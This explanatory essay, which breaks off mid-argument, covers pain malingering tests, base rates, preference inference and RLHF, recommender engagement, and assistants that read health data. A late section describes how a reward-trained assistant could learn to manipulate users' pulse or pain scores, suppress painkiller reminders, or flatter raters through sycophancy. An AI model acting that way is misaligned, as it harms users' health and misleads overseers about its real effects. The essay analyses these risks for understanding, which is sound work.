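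The review has even less support for its statement that exaggeration may occur in almost 50% of women and about a third of men. Those figures are average rates from two sets of studies, not separate rates for women and men. The average was 47% in studies where at least 40% of participants were women, and 31% in studies with fewer women. On average, women made up about 49% of participants in the first set and 30% in the second. For sex alone to explain the gap, about 90% of women and 6% of men would have to be exaggerating, which is absurd. Something else about the studies, such as their criteria or the kinds of patients, must explain much of the difference.

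The critique makes the 35% figure much less certain, but it doesn't show that the true rate is low. Fishbain's lower estimate also came from studies that had no reliable way to tell who was malingering.

### Evidence from incentives and warnings

Forensic assessors have a better argument than the pooled estimate, because they can show that incentives matter without knowing which individuals are malingering. Aronoff and colleagues cite a study in which 36% of chronic pain patients in a lawsuit showed signs of malingering, compared with none of those who weren't. *Effort testing in patients with fibromyalgia and disability incentives* (Gervais, Russell and colleagues, 2001) found that many fibromyalgia patients who were receiving or seeking disability benefits failed validity tests for memory. Aronoff's team gives the rates as 44% of applicants and 23% of those already on benefits.

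People who sue or seek benefits may be sicker than those who don't, which could explain part of the difference. Another result from Gervais's group is harder to explain this way. Half of the chronic pain patients seeking compensation failed validity tests, but only 6% failed when the researchers warned patients that a poor performance would cast doubt on their claims. If pain, fatigue or medication had caused most of the failures, a warning shouldn't have prevented them. The warning may only have taught patients which test to pass, but most of them were still able to pass it.

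This is strong evidence that many claimants underperform when they have a reason to, and that they can stop. It doesn't show that half of them feigned pain, since the test measured memory, not pain. Some may have had all the pain they reported and not tried very hard on a task that seemed irrelevant to it.

Aronoff and colleagues report that a 10% increase in workers' compensation benefits leads to about 10% more claims and makes the average claim 2 to 11% longer. Some of this increase may be malingering, but higher benefits also let people in real pain stay home when they would otherwise have had to work. Compensation seems to have only a small effect on how much pain people report. In a meta-analysis of 32 studies, people receiving compensation reported about 6% more pain than others. Most recipients also lose money by not working, and half receive less than 50% of their earlier net earnings.

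Assessors can also argue that good testing helps honest claimants. *The assessment of performance and self-report validity in persons claiming pain-related disability* (2013) argues that using several different tests makes it easier to detect invalid claims and reduces the risk of rejecting valid ones. Without tests, an insurer that suspects fraud may rely on an examiner's hunch, which is harder to challenge and probably less accurate.

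### Implausible answers without a lawsuit

If incentives explained most exaggeration, exaggeration should be rare among ordinary patients. Smith and colleagues tested this by giving the Personal Problems Questionnaire to 77 people from a British hospital's pain clinic and pain management program, and excluded two for inconsistent answers. Only four of the 77 were involved in a lawsuit, although about a third received disability benefits.

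Many still reported implausible symptoms. On the physical scale, 26 of 73 people (36%) scored above the cutoff, as did 24 of 72 (33%) on the emotional scale and 14 of 73 (19%) on the cognitive scale. The cutoff is fairly low. Each scale has 12 questions, and for most people, answering "sometimes" to five of them is enough to be classed as "likely noncredible".

People with implausible physical complaints reported much more severe pain, averaging 24 out of 33 for the sensory side of their pain, compared with 15 for the others. Implausible emotional and cognitive answers were about two to three times as common among people with benefits or a lawsuit, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for pain severity. Implausible physical complaints occurred in 44% of people with benefits or a lawsuit and 30% of those without, which wasn't a significant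 difference either.

Smith's team concludes that financial incentives probably don't explain the high overall rate, and that distress may. This is plausible, since almost a third of the people without benefits or a lawsuit also gave implausible physical answers. But the study had too few participants to rule out a large effect of incentives. Its data are consistent with incentives doing anything from modestly reducing the odds of implausible emotional answers to raising them nearly sevenfold.

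Adjusting for severity is also a problem because the study measured it only through patients' own reports. If benefits led some people to exaggerate both their pain and their other symptoms, adjusting for reported pain would hide part of that effect. The link between implausible answers and *reported* severity could therefore reflect severe pain, general exaggeration or both.

The patients also took a memory test, the Medical Symptom Validity Test. Seven of the 72 failed it, and 21 of the 26 people with implausible physical complaints passed. An assessor using only the questionnaire would have suspected about a third of the patients, compared with about a tenth using only the memory test.

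### What a failed test means

Even if researchers agreed on how accurate a validity test was, the chance that a flagged patient is malingering would still depend on how common malingering is where the test is used. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 10% are malingering, it flags 60 of the 100 malingerers and 90 of the 900 honest patients. Of the 150 people flagged, 60, or 40%, are malingering.

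Now suppose an insurer gives the same test to 1,000 claimants, 40% of whom are malingering. It flags 240 of the 400 malingerers and 60 of the 600 honest claimants, so 80% of the people flagged are malingering. An assessor who learned from such cases to trust the test would be wrong about most of the people it flagged at the clinic.

A failed test would be even weaker evidence of feigned pain for a private assistant that doesn't decide whether anyone gets paid, because its users have little to gain by deceiving it.

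Assessors reply that they don't rely on a single test. If someone has to fail two tests of this accuracy and the errors are independent, 36 of the 100 malingerers at the clinic fail both, but only 9 of the 900 honest patients do. The share of correct accusations rises from 40% to 80%. But the errors may not be independent, because exhaustion or strong medication can make an honest patient fail both tests. If half of the honest patients who fail one test also fail the other, 45 of them fail both. If the number of malingerers stays at 36, only 44% of the accusations are correct, which is little better than the 40% from one test.

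Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Collinearity, tetrachoric correlation, and criterion group assignment of examinees* describes recent objections that validity tests overlap too much for assessors to combine them in this way, and examines how closely the tests are related in 313 civil cases. The overlap may depend on who is tested, since the tests could be nearly independent in healthy people but strongly related in people whose pain keeps them awake.

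### A base rate from the disputed test

To interpret a failed validity test, an assessor needs to know the base rate, meaning how common feigning is among the people being tested. But researchers usually estimate the base rate by counting how many people fail validity tests or meet criteria that include those tests. The estimate therefore depends on the tests' accuracy, which the two sides dispute.

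Suppose that 35% of a group of claimants fail a test with a sensitivity of 60%. If its specificity is 90%, half of the group must be malingering, because 60% of malingerers and 10% of honest claimants would fail, and an equal mix of the two gives a failure rate of 35%. If the specificity is only 75%, the same result means about 29% are malingering. At 65%, nobody need be malingering, since 35% of honest claimants would fail.

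A calculation by Roor and colleagues has a version of this problem. They combined studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary clinical care and found that 16% failed a validity test for memory. In the few studies that excluded people with possible incentives, 10% failed. They then used these failure rates as the base rates of underperformance for a test with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%. They calculated that, among people who fail, 43% of those without an incentive and 57% of those with one are underperforming.

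But with a specificity of 90%, a test would fail 10% of patients even if they were all doing their best. If we take these figures literally, nobody in the group without incentives was underperforming, and every failure there was a false alarm. The same correction lowers the base rate in the 16% group to about 10%. The real specificity may well be higher, in which case some of those failures did reflect underperformance. Roor's team says that even 57% isn't enough to judge someone and recommends using several tests.

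The rates also varied a lot by test. On average, 25% of patients failed one widely used test, the Word Memory Test, and 9% failed another, the Test of Memory Malingering. Differences between the patients who took each test may explain some of this, but a clinic that estimated its base rate from a single test could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need to know who is faking, so they can ask volunteers to fake symptoms. In one such study, the Medical Symptom Validity Test classified everyone correctly, according to Smith and colleagues. But healthy volunteers who pretend for an afternoon may behave differently from someone who has been claiming disability for two years, and the honest comparison group may not be in pain.

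The alternative is to study real claimants and use criteria to classify them as malingering or honest, as the studies in Darzi's review did. This makes the sample realistic, but the researchers don't know who was really malingering. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* tested one questionnaire with both methods and found that it separated suspected malingerers from other people but had poor specificity.

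For many diseases, doctors eventually learn whether a test was right, because the patient gets sick or doesn't. Drob and colleagues argue that malingering can't be confirmed this way. A court may decide the case, but the experts often still disagree.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the disputed criteria. A score far below chance is hard to explain unless the person knew the answers. Video of someone lifting furniture can disprove a claim that they can't lift anything, though not a claim that lifting hurts. The effect of the warning in Gervais's study also doesn't depend on labeling anyone a malingerer. This evidence makes it reasonable to think feigning is common enough among claimants to matter, but it doesn't distinguish a rate of 15% from 40% well.

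### Tests and brain scans in court

A judge or jury normally decides whether a witness is telling the truth, so Clarke and colleagues think medical assessors should describe inconsistencies and let the court decide whether the person is malingering. Leonhard and Leonhard (2024) go further in *Neuropsychological Malingering Determination*, calling the use of validity tests to identify malingering an "illusion of scientific lie detection". In response, researchers who work on the tests question the scientific rigor of that argument in *The (Small) World of Validity Test Research According to Leonhard and Leonhard*.

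Brain scans face the same objections and have less research behind them. US federal courts and many state courts decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly by asking whether researchers have tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other scientists accept it. The scan in the Koch case, which compared responses to stimulation of each arm, had no established error rate for detecting false claims of chronic pain. To establish one, researchers would have to scan claimants they knew were lying, so they would again face the problem of identifying them.

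The Neurologic Pain Signature's success with painful heat doesn't help settle a claim of chronic pain, because both sides in court might agree that heat hurts the claimant. The IASP task force that set conditions for brain markers in 2017 also concluded that using scans to support or dispute a claim of chronic pain was not justified.

A scan could still help with a narrower question, such as whether a claimant who reports no feeling in one hand has a simple nerve injury. A clear brain response to touching that hand would be evidence against such an injury. It wouldn't show that the claimant was lying, because the signal could reach the brain without the person feeling anything.

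### How Social Security treats reports of pain

Benefits agencies have to decide millions of claims without a reliable test. The US Social Security Administration explains how it evaluates pain and other symptoms in a 2016 ruling, SSR 16-3p. Its adjudicators first ask whether the claimant has a medical condition that could reasonably be expected to produce the symptoms. Objective medical evidence, such as examination findings or laboratory results, has to establish that condition, so the claimant's word alone isn't enough at this step.

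If there is such a condition, the adjudicator considers how intense and persistent the symptoms are and how much they limit the person's ability to work. At this stage, the adjudicator may not reject what the claimant says *solely* because the medical findings don't support the severity they describe. A scan showing a damaged disc could help establish a condition for the person with the bad back, but if the damage was only mild, that couldn't by itself refute their pain rating of 8.

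Adjudicators compare the claimant's statements with the rest of the record, including daily activities, treatment, side effects of medication and what the claimant has told doctors over time. They also have to consider innocent explanations for inconsistencies. Someone may have rated their pain a 4 in March and an 8 in May because it got worse, or may have stopped treatment because they couldn't afford it.

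An earlier ruling, from 1996, told adjudicators to assess claimants' "credibility". The agency dropped the word in 2016 to make clear that adjudicators should evaluate symptoms, not character. An adjudicator can therefore find that the evidence doesn't support the claimed limitations without deciding whether the claimant lied, exaggerated unintentionally or filled in the form during a bad week.

The process still disadvantages people whose pain has no visible cause, because they may fail at the first step however consistent their reports are. It also relies on human judgment. Darzi and colleagues cite a review in which experts who assessed the same patients often disagreed about whether they could work, with a median reliability of only 0.45. But the process gives claimants little reason to inflate a single score. Someone who turned a 6 into an 8 would also need their accounts of daily life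 and treatment to fit the higher number, often including accounts that doctors had recorded long before the claim.

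## What people say and what they choose in preference inference

An assistant that knew exactly how much someone's back hurt would still have to work out what they want to do about it from their words or behavior. Pain researchers mostly treat a person's report as the standard, but Biechy, Li and colleagues point out in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) that methods for training AI systems typically treat behavior as the reliable guide to what people want.

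### The noisy-rational model

If people always chose what they valued most, one choice between tea and coffee would show which they preferred. But people are inconsistent, so researchers usually assume that the chance of choosing an option rises with its value. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula for a choice between A and B:

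chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*β* × (value of A − value of B)))

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *β* is the *rationality parameter*, which measures how consistently someone chooses the better option. If A is worth 1 point more than B, a person with a *β* of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and a person with a *β* of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. A person with a *β* of 0 chooses at random. Researchers call people whose choices fit this formula *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*.

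A system infers values by using the formula in reverse. If someone drinks tea on 73 mornings out of 100, *β* times the difference in value must be about 1. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns values that would make those comparisons likely, and the chatbot learns to produce responses to which the reward model assigns a high value.

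The choices determine only the product of *β* and the difference in value, so a person who strongly prefers tea but chooses carelessly can make the same choices as a person who slightly prefers tea and chooses carefully.

### One walk a week

Suppose the watch shows that the person with the bad back goes for a walk one day in seven. The odds of walking are 1 to 6, so with a *β* of 1, walking must be worth 1.79 points less to them than staying at home (the natural logarithm of 1/6 is −1.79). At least two explanations fit:

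1. They love walking. It is worth 3 points more than staying at home, but the extra pain costs them 4.79 points.
2. They don't care for walking. It is worth 1.79 points less than staying at home, and pain doesn't affect the choice because their back hurts just as much on the sofa.

Both explanations predict one walk a week, so a year of step counts would fit them equally well. But if a treatment removed the pain, the first person would walk on about 95% of days, and the second would still walk once a week. An assistant should help the first person find a physiotherapist or a shorter route, and stop suggesting walks to the second.

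A sincere statement can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose they are equally likely, and the assistant asks whether the person misses walking. If 80% of people who miss it would say so, and 10% of those who don't would say so out of politeness, a "yes" raises the chance of the first explanation from 50% to 89%, while the step count leaves it at 50%.

Behavior could also settle the question if the pain varied, since only the first person would walk more on days with less pain. But the assistant would need to know which days those were, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the person.

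### Why more observation may not help

Comparing good and bad days works only if people roughly pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which contains everything the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behavior and any set of values, there is a planner that would produce that behavior from those values.

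The same week of walking therefore fits three extreme accounts. The person may value exactly what they do and never make a mistake. They may value nothing and act from habit. Or they may value the opposite of what they do and get every decision wrong. All three accounts predict every step equally well, though the third sounds absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. A program can construct each of the extreme accounts from the behavior itself with a few extra lines. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account also adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. They also conjecture that a sensible account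 is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

A system therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to value or what counts as a mistake, and it can't learn these from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time.

The same problem applies to speech, because talking is also behavior. One possible planner makes people say "I miss my walks" when they hate walking. The statement settles the walking example only if we assume that people's sincere statements about what they want are usually roughly accurate. That is a modest assumption compared with a full theory of human error, and a system that relies on step counts needs an assumption too. But assuming that self-reports are accurate has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how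 people assess their own values.

Biechy and colleagues prove that the problem arises even with a fairly ordinary planner, not just with absurd ones. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each turns out. Suppose 80% of someone's walks go well, but they expect pain and register only half of the good walks as good, so they experience 40% of their walks as good. Now suppose a second person starts with the same beliefs and judges every walk correctly, but only 40% of their walks go well. The two people's choices will follow the same pattern. No amount of watching can distinguish them, although only the first would benefit from a reminder that most walks go well.

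Biechy and colleagues show that a system can detect one kind of bias, in which people discount bad results more as they become surer of an option. The system makes that option fail several times in a row, and biased people keep choosing it after unbiased people have given up. The test wouldn't work on the walker, who registers every bad walk correctly and misses only good ones. Users would also probably rather answer a question than have their walks sabotaged. The researchers exclude users' feedback from the model, partly because a system that relied on it might reinforce the bias it was meant to detect.

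*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related limit for people who are still learning what they prefer. If a system knows only that they learn to avoid serious mistakes, it can infer from their choices which action they prefer in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the other actions. The system can learn more if it assumes they are noisily rational.

Horter and colleagues try to improve the noisy-rational model. A fixed *β* treats all mistakes as random, but many are systematic. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a known cognitive bias influenced each comparison, and lower *β* where bias seems likely, so that those comparisons count for less. Even when biased answers outnumbered correct ones by three to one in the training data, the resulting chatbot preferred the biased answers less often than one trained in the usual way. This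 is encouraging, but their questions had known unbiased answers to compare with, and nobody has such an answer for whether a walk is worth the pain.

### When choices should count for more

What people say is weaker evidence when they are predicting their own behavior. Someone who has walked once a week for a year and says "I'll walk every day next month" probably won't, even if they mean it. Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for the gap between what people say they would do and what they do.

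*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) compares what people said they would do with what they did, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. In 2016, people under 65 estimated their chance of working for pay two years later if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and whether they were working. Based on the 2016 answers, poor health makes people about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. Estimates based on what people actually did were smaller.

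Comparing people who become ill with those who don't is difficult because the two groups may already differ. The researchers use the stated answers to sort people into types, without assuming that the answers are accurate. Suppose half of 1,000 workers are keen on their jobs and half are reluctant. Poor health raises the chance of being out of work from 10% to 30% for the keen workers and from 40% to 60% for the reluctant ones, an increase of 20 points for both. If 160 of the 200 workers in poor health are reluctant, 54% of the unhealthy workers will be out of work, compared with 23% of the healthy ones. The raw difference is 31 points, but comparing workers within each type gives the correct 20. This works even if everyone overestimates how long they will keep working, as long as the keen and the reluctant give different answers.

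In the retirement data, the combined estimate was close to the one from actual choices alone. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias mattered more here than differences between the people who became ill and those who didn't, provided that the stated answers capture those differences. Someone who wants to predict how many people will stop working when they get ill should therefore give more weight to what people did than to what they said they would do. But those who kept working didn't necessarily want to, since some may have needed the salary.

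Choices are better evidence of what someone *wants* when they have made the same choice many times, know how it turns out and face no obvious obstacle. If the person with the bad back asks for morning exercise reminders but dismisses them all, and acts on every reminder that happens to arrive in the evening, the assistant has good reason to suggest evenings.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

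How well people's words match their choices also depends on what they are describing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first scored the importance of seven qualities in an AI system, such as being factual or creative. They then held about six conversations each with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

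Length predicted the ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured, although it wasn't one of the seven listed qualities. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and language typical of a refusal subtracted 2.1.

How closely people's ratings matched the qualities they called important depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. When the measure was a simple feature of the text, such as the number of figures and names for factuality, people who cared more about a quality gave its text feature only 0.08 points more weight, which is indistinguishable from zero. The figure was 0.93 when the researchers instead used other participants' perceptions of each model. Some of the apparent gap between words and choices was therefore probably due to flaws in the text measures. Averaging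 over many people may also have made the perception-based measure more reliable.

Specific requests were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight. The software that searched for these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the true relationship is uncertain.

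None of this helped much to predict an individual's ratings. A model that ignored personal differences put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding the best personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, but six conversations are too few to measure them well. An assistant that someone has used for only a week should be similarly cautious about what it infers from their choices.

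Choices can also be unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each. Six of the pairs were repeated throughout. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The noisy-rational model predicts this pattern, because people should be least consistent when two options are close in value.

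Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. The researchers compared these scores with weights inferred from the choices. The two differed most among people whose answers were most stable. Their choices seemed to depend on a few features, but they reported being influenced by more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them. These people may have overestimated how much they took into account. Or they may have considered every feature and found that most rarely changed their choice, in which case their description was accurate and the inferred weights missed part of their thinking.

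Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The choices don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices.

### Feeds that people keep scrolling

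Social media companies have used revealed preferences on the largest scale, by showing people more of what they click on and linger over. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who refills a guest's bowl of potato chips after seeing the guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may want someone to take the bowl away.

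In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app. After each post, there is some chance that the impulsive side takes over and moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The researchers count the reflective side's preferences as the user's real preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

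Suppose the reflective side has had enough after an average of 10 posts. Each of those is worth 1.5 points, later ones are worth nothing, and every post costs 1 point of time that the person could have spent elsewhere. If the impulsive side takes over with probability *p*, the person reads *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) extra posts on average:

| Chance that impulse takes over | Average posts per visit | Benefit to the person |
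|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19 | −4 |

As the feed becomes more tempting, visits get longer and the person gets less out of them. At 90%, the reflective side expects to lose by opening the app, so the person stops opening it. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. But visits can also get longer because the posts are better. If the reflective side stayed interested for 14 posts and impulse played no part, the visit would be worth 7 points. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell whether a 14-post visit was worth 1 point or 7.

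Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence. The study covered 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

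The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the plain chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, people's stated preferences differed from what held their attention.

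When the researchers instead ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. A feed can follow people's stated wishes and still be bad for public debate. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and a larger pool might have included more civil posts from opponents.

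Smaller studies support this. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts in people's engagement-based feeds and the order that best matched values they had chosen. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), users of the film site Letterboxd were more satisfied with recommendations when they could describe what they wanted in words. They liked 16% of the recommended films with this option and 14% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. A system that measured only likes would have missed most of the improvement. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers deliberately excluded people without this gap, so the study can't show how common it is.

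### Rewards from faces and brains

Choices and ratings take some effort, but people also react without trying to communicate anything, for instance by frowning at a robot vacuum cleaner. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to teach software from such reactions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants had a reason to care because their pay depended on the taxi's score.

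With the objects disguised, six of the researchers first tried to rank the three events from best to worst by watching the participants' faces. On average, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 41% to 78%. A neural network trained on the faces could also rank the events, and it helped a simulated taxi improve while people watched.

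Faces therefore contain some information about what people want, but it is ambiguous. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. The network also learned from labels based on the taxi's score. Using the score this way is reasonable when people want a high score because they are paid for it, but most everyday situations have no score.

Newer systems use brain signals as feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) use *error-related potentials*, EEG responses that occur when someone perceives a mistake. Both papers present the responses' being automatic and involuntary as an advantage, because a person can give feedback without interrupting the task. The drawback is that the person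 can't hold back or revise them. For example, someone might react to a robot's sudden swerve as a mistake before seeing that the robot swerved to avoid a cat.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light to record blood flow at the front of the brain in 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot. Software then used the recordings to classify the robot's actions as good or bad, scoring 0.67 to 0.72 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The robot learned faster when these classifications adjusted its estimates of how good each action was, but not when they adjusted the reward itself. The benefit shrank when the researchers added random errors to the classifications, which suggests that the brain data helped.

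But the researchers had labeled an action as good if it was close to the best way of completing the task, whatever the person thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not match the participants' own judgments. Someone might want the robot to move more slowly because it frightens them, and a system trained this way would learn to treat that reaction as an error. As with signals of pain, the approach is most promising for people who can't speak or move, who are also the least able to point out such a mistake.

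### When a system tries to raise the score

So far, the system has only used people's words and signals to learn what they want. Once it earns a reward for improving those words and signals, it can earn that reward by changing them without helping the person.

An assistant rewarded whenever a user's watch showed a calm pulse might learn to recommend breathing exercises, but it might also learn to discourage exercise, exciting football matches and calls to a difficult sister. It could learn this by trying different suggestions and repeating the ones that were followed by a lower pulse, without any plan to manipulate the user. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a definition of manipulation that fits this case, in which the system pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own values.

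So far, we seem to lack evidence that a system has learned to alter someone's bodily signals in a harmful way. The closest experiment, by Zadok and colleagues (described by Cui and colleagues), was harmless. It steered a software agent toward behavior likely to make people smile, which helped the agent explore. The Twitter study is better evidence of the danger, because engagement is a signal too. Twitter's algorithm selected tweets for engagement, and those tweets left readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier than the chronological feed did.

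Reports have the same weakness. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one are equally useful, and people prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the noisy-rational model with a *β* of 1, the reward model scores the flattering answer about 0.4 points higher. A chatbot that only maximizes this reward will then flatter people every time, even though raters preferred flattery only 60% of the time. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

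Good evidence supports the first step. Chen and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people prefer responses that agree with them, and Hosking and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are. In the PRISM data, people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to give longer answers to people who say they want facts.

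The second step is less certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes mathematically how raters' preferences affect the reward that a chatbot learns from. It gives a counterexample in which people's comparisons favor one class of answers, but the reward model gives that class a lower average score. This can happen when people's choices don't fit the noisy-rational formula. Rewarding satisfied reports is therefore likely, but not certain, to produce flattery.

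Biechy and colleagues worry that, over time, a chatbot that agrees with people's mistaken expectations keeps them from discovering the mistake. If the person with the bad back believes that walking damages their spine, a flattering assistant will agree, and they will walk less and have fewer good walks that could change their mind. Their choices will then match their words, but both will be based on the same error.

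Pain scores would be easy to influence in this way. In Koban and colleagues' experiment, other people's ratings swayed a person's own. An assistant rewarded for lower scores could learn by chance to mention how little pain other patients report just before asking for a score. Its developers might notice if the scores fell while the person took as many painkillers as before. But if they then also rewarded the assistant for lower painkiller use, it could reduce that too, perhaps by no longer reminding the person to take painkillers.

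## What an assistant should do when words and data disagree

An assistant that can read someone's watch data is now an ordinary consumer product. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting adults in the US connect Apple Health and their medical records to ChatGPT. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT can use the connected data, such as sleep, activity, medications and lab results, in any conversation where it seems relevant. In one screenshot, it recommends a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity and a missed workout. If that user were the person with the bad back, they might have missed the workout because of pain.

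According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also send unprompted updates, such as when it detects a new trend in someone's Apple Health data. Many other wearables connect through Apple Health, but some of their scores don't transfer, so the assistant may see fewer signals than the person does.

Assistants can also look for distress in what people write. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used software that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows users where to find help.

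### Company rules on wellbeing and autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest level, where users can easily override them, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Nobody can override the rules at the top, which mostly concern serious harm. If someone mentions suicide, the assistant should let them talk, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources when the danger is imminent. It shouldn't refuse to engage or change the subject. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

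Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. If a life is at risk, Claude should at least point the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, regardless of instructions from the business that deployed it.

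So both companies favor autonomy in everyday matters and some intervention in emergencies, but this doesn't settle how much evidence an assistant needs before it treats someone who says "I'm fine" as being in an emergency. The Model Spec gives data from outside tools "no authority", which only means that the assistant shouldn't obey instructions hidden in the data. It can still treat a step count as evidence. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. An assistant would misapply that guidance if it treated a pain score as a false premise because the person's pulse was normal.

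### Paternalism and neglect

An assistant with access to health data may become paternalistic and override people's judgment for their own good. Someone who has had back pain for ten years knows a lot about it that no watch records. If the assistant keeps asking whether they are really all right, it treats a competent adult as a patient under observation. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) reports that 14 participants ignored mismatches between their smartwatch scores and how they felt, because they trusted their feelings. One participant's watch recorded more than seven hours of good sleep after a night that hadn't felt like that at all. People who feel watched can also disconnect the data or stop confiding in the assistant, which then has less information when something is seriously wrong.

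The opposite worry is neglect, because an assistant that accepts every "I'm fine" will leave some people alone in an emergency. Respect for autonomy can become an excuse for not paying attention. Some people are too ill or ashamed to ask for help, and others have stopped asking because it didn't help before. In *Patient-Made Knowledge Networks* (2026), a study of online communities for long COVID, patients described medical professionals who discredited their symptoms, and women in particular reported being told they had anxiety or depression. Someone with that experience may well give a short, reassuring answer to the next person who asks, and an assistant that takes it at face value would fail them again.

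An assistant can be paternalistic by disbelieving a self-reported 8, or neglectful by believing it but doing nothing. Neither worry justifies always trusting the report or always trusting the data. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the person needs help. If the assistant acts and they don't need it, the cost is *N*, for a needless act. If it doesn't act and they do need help, the cost is *M*, for a missed need. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *N*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means

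*p* > *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*)

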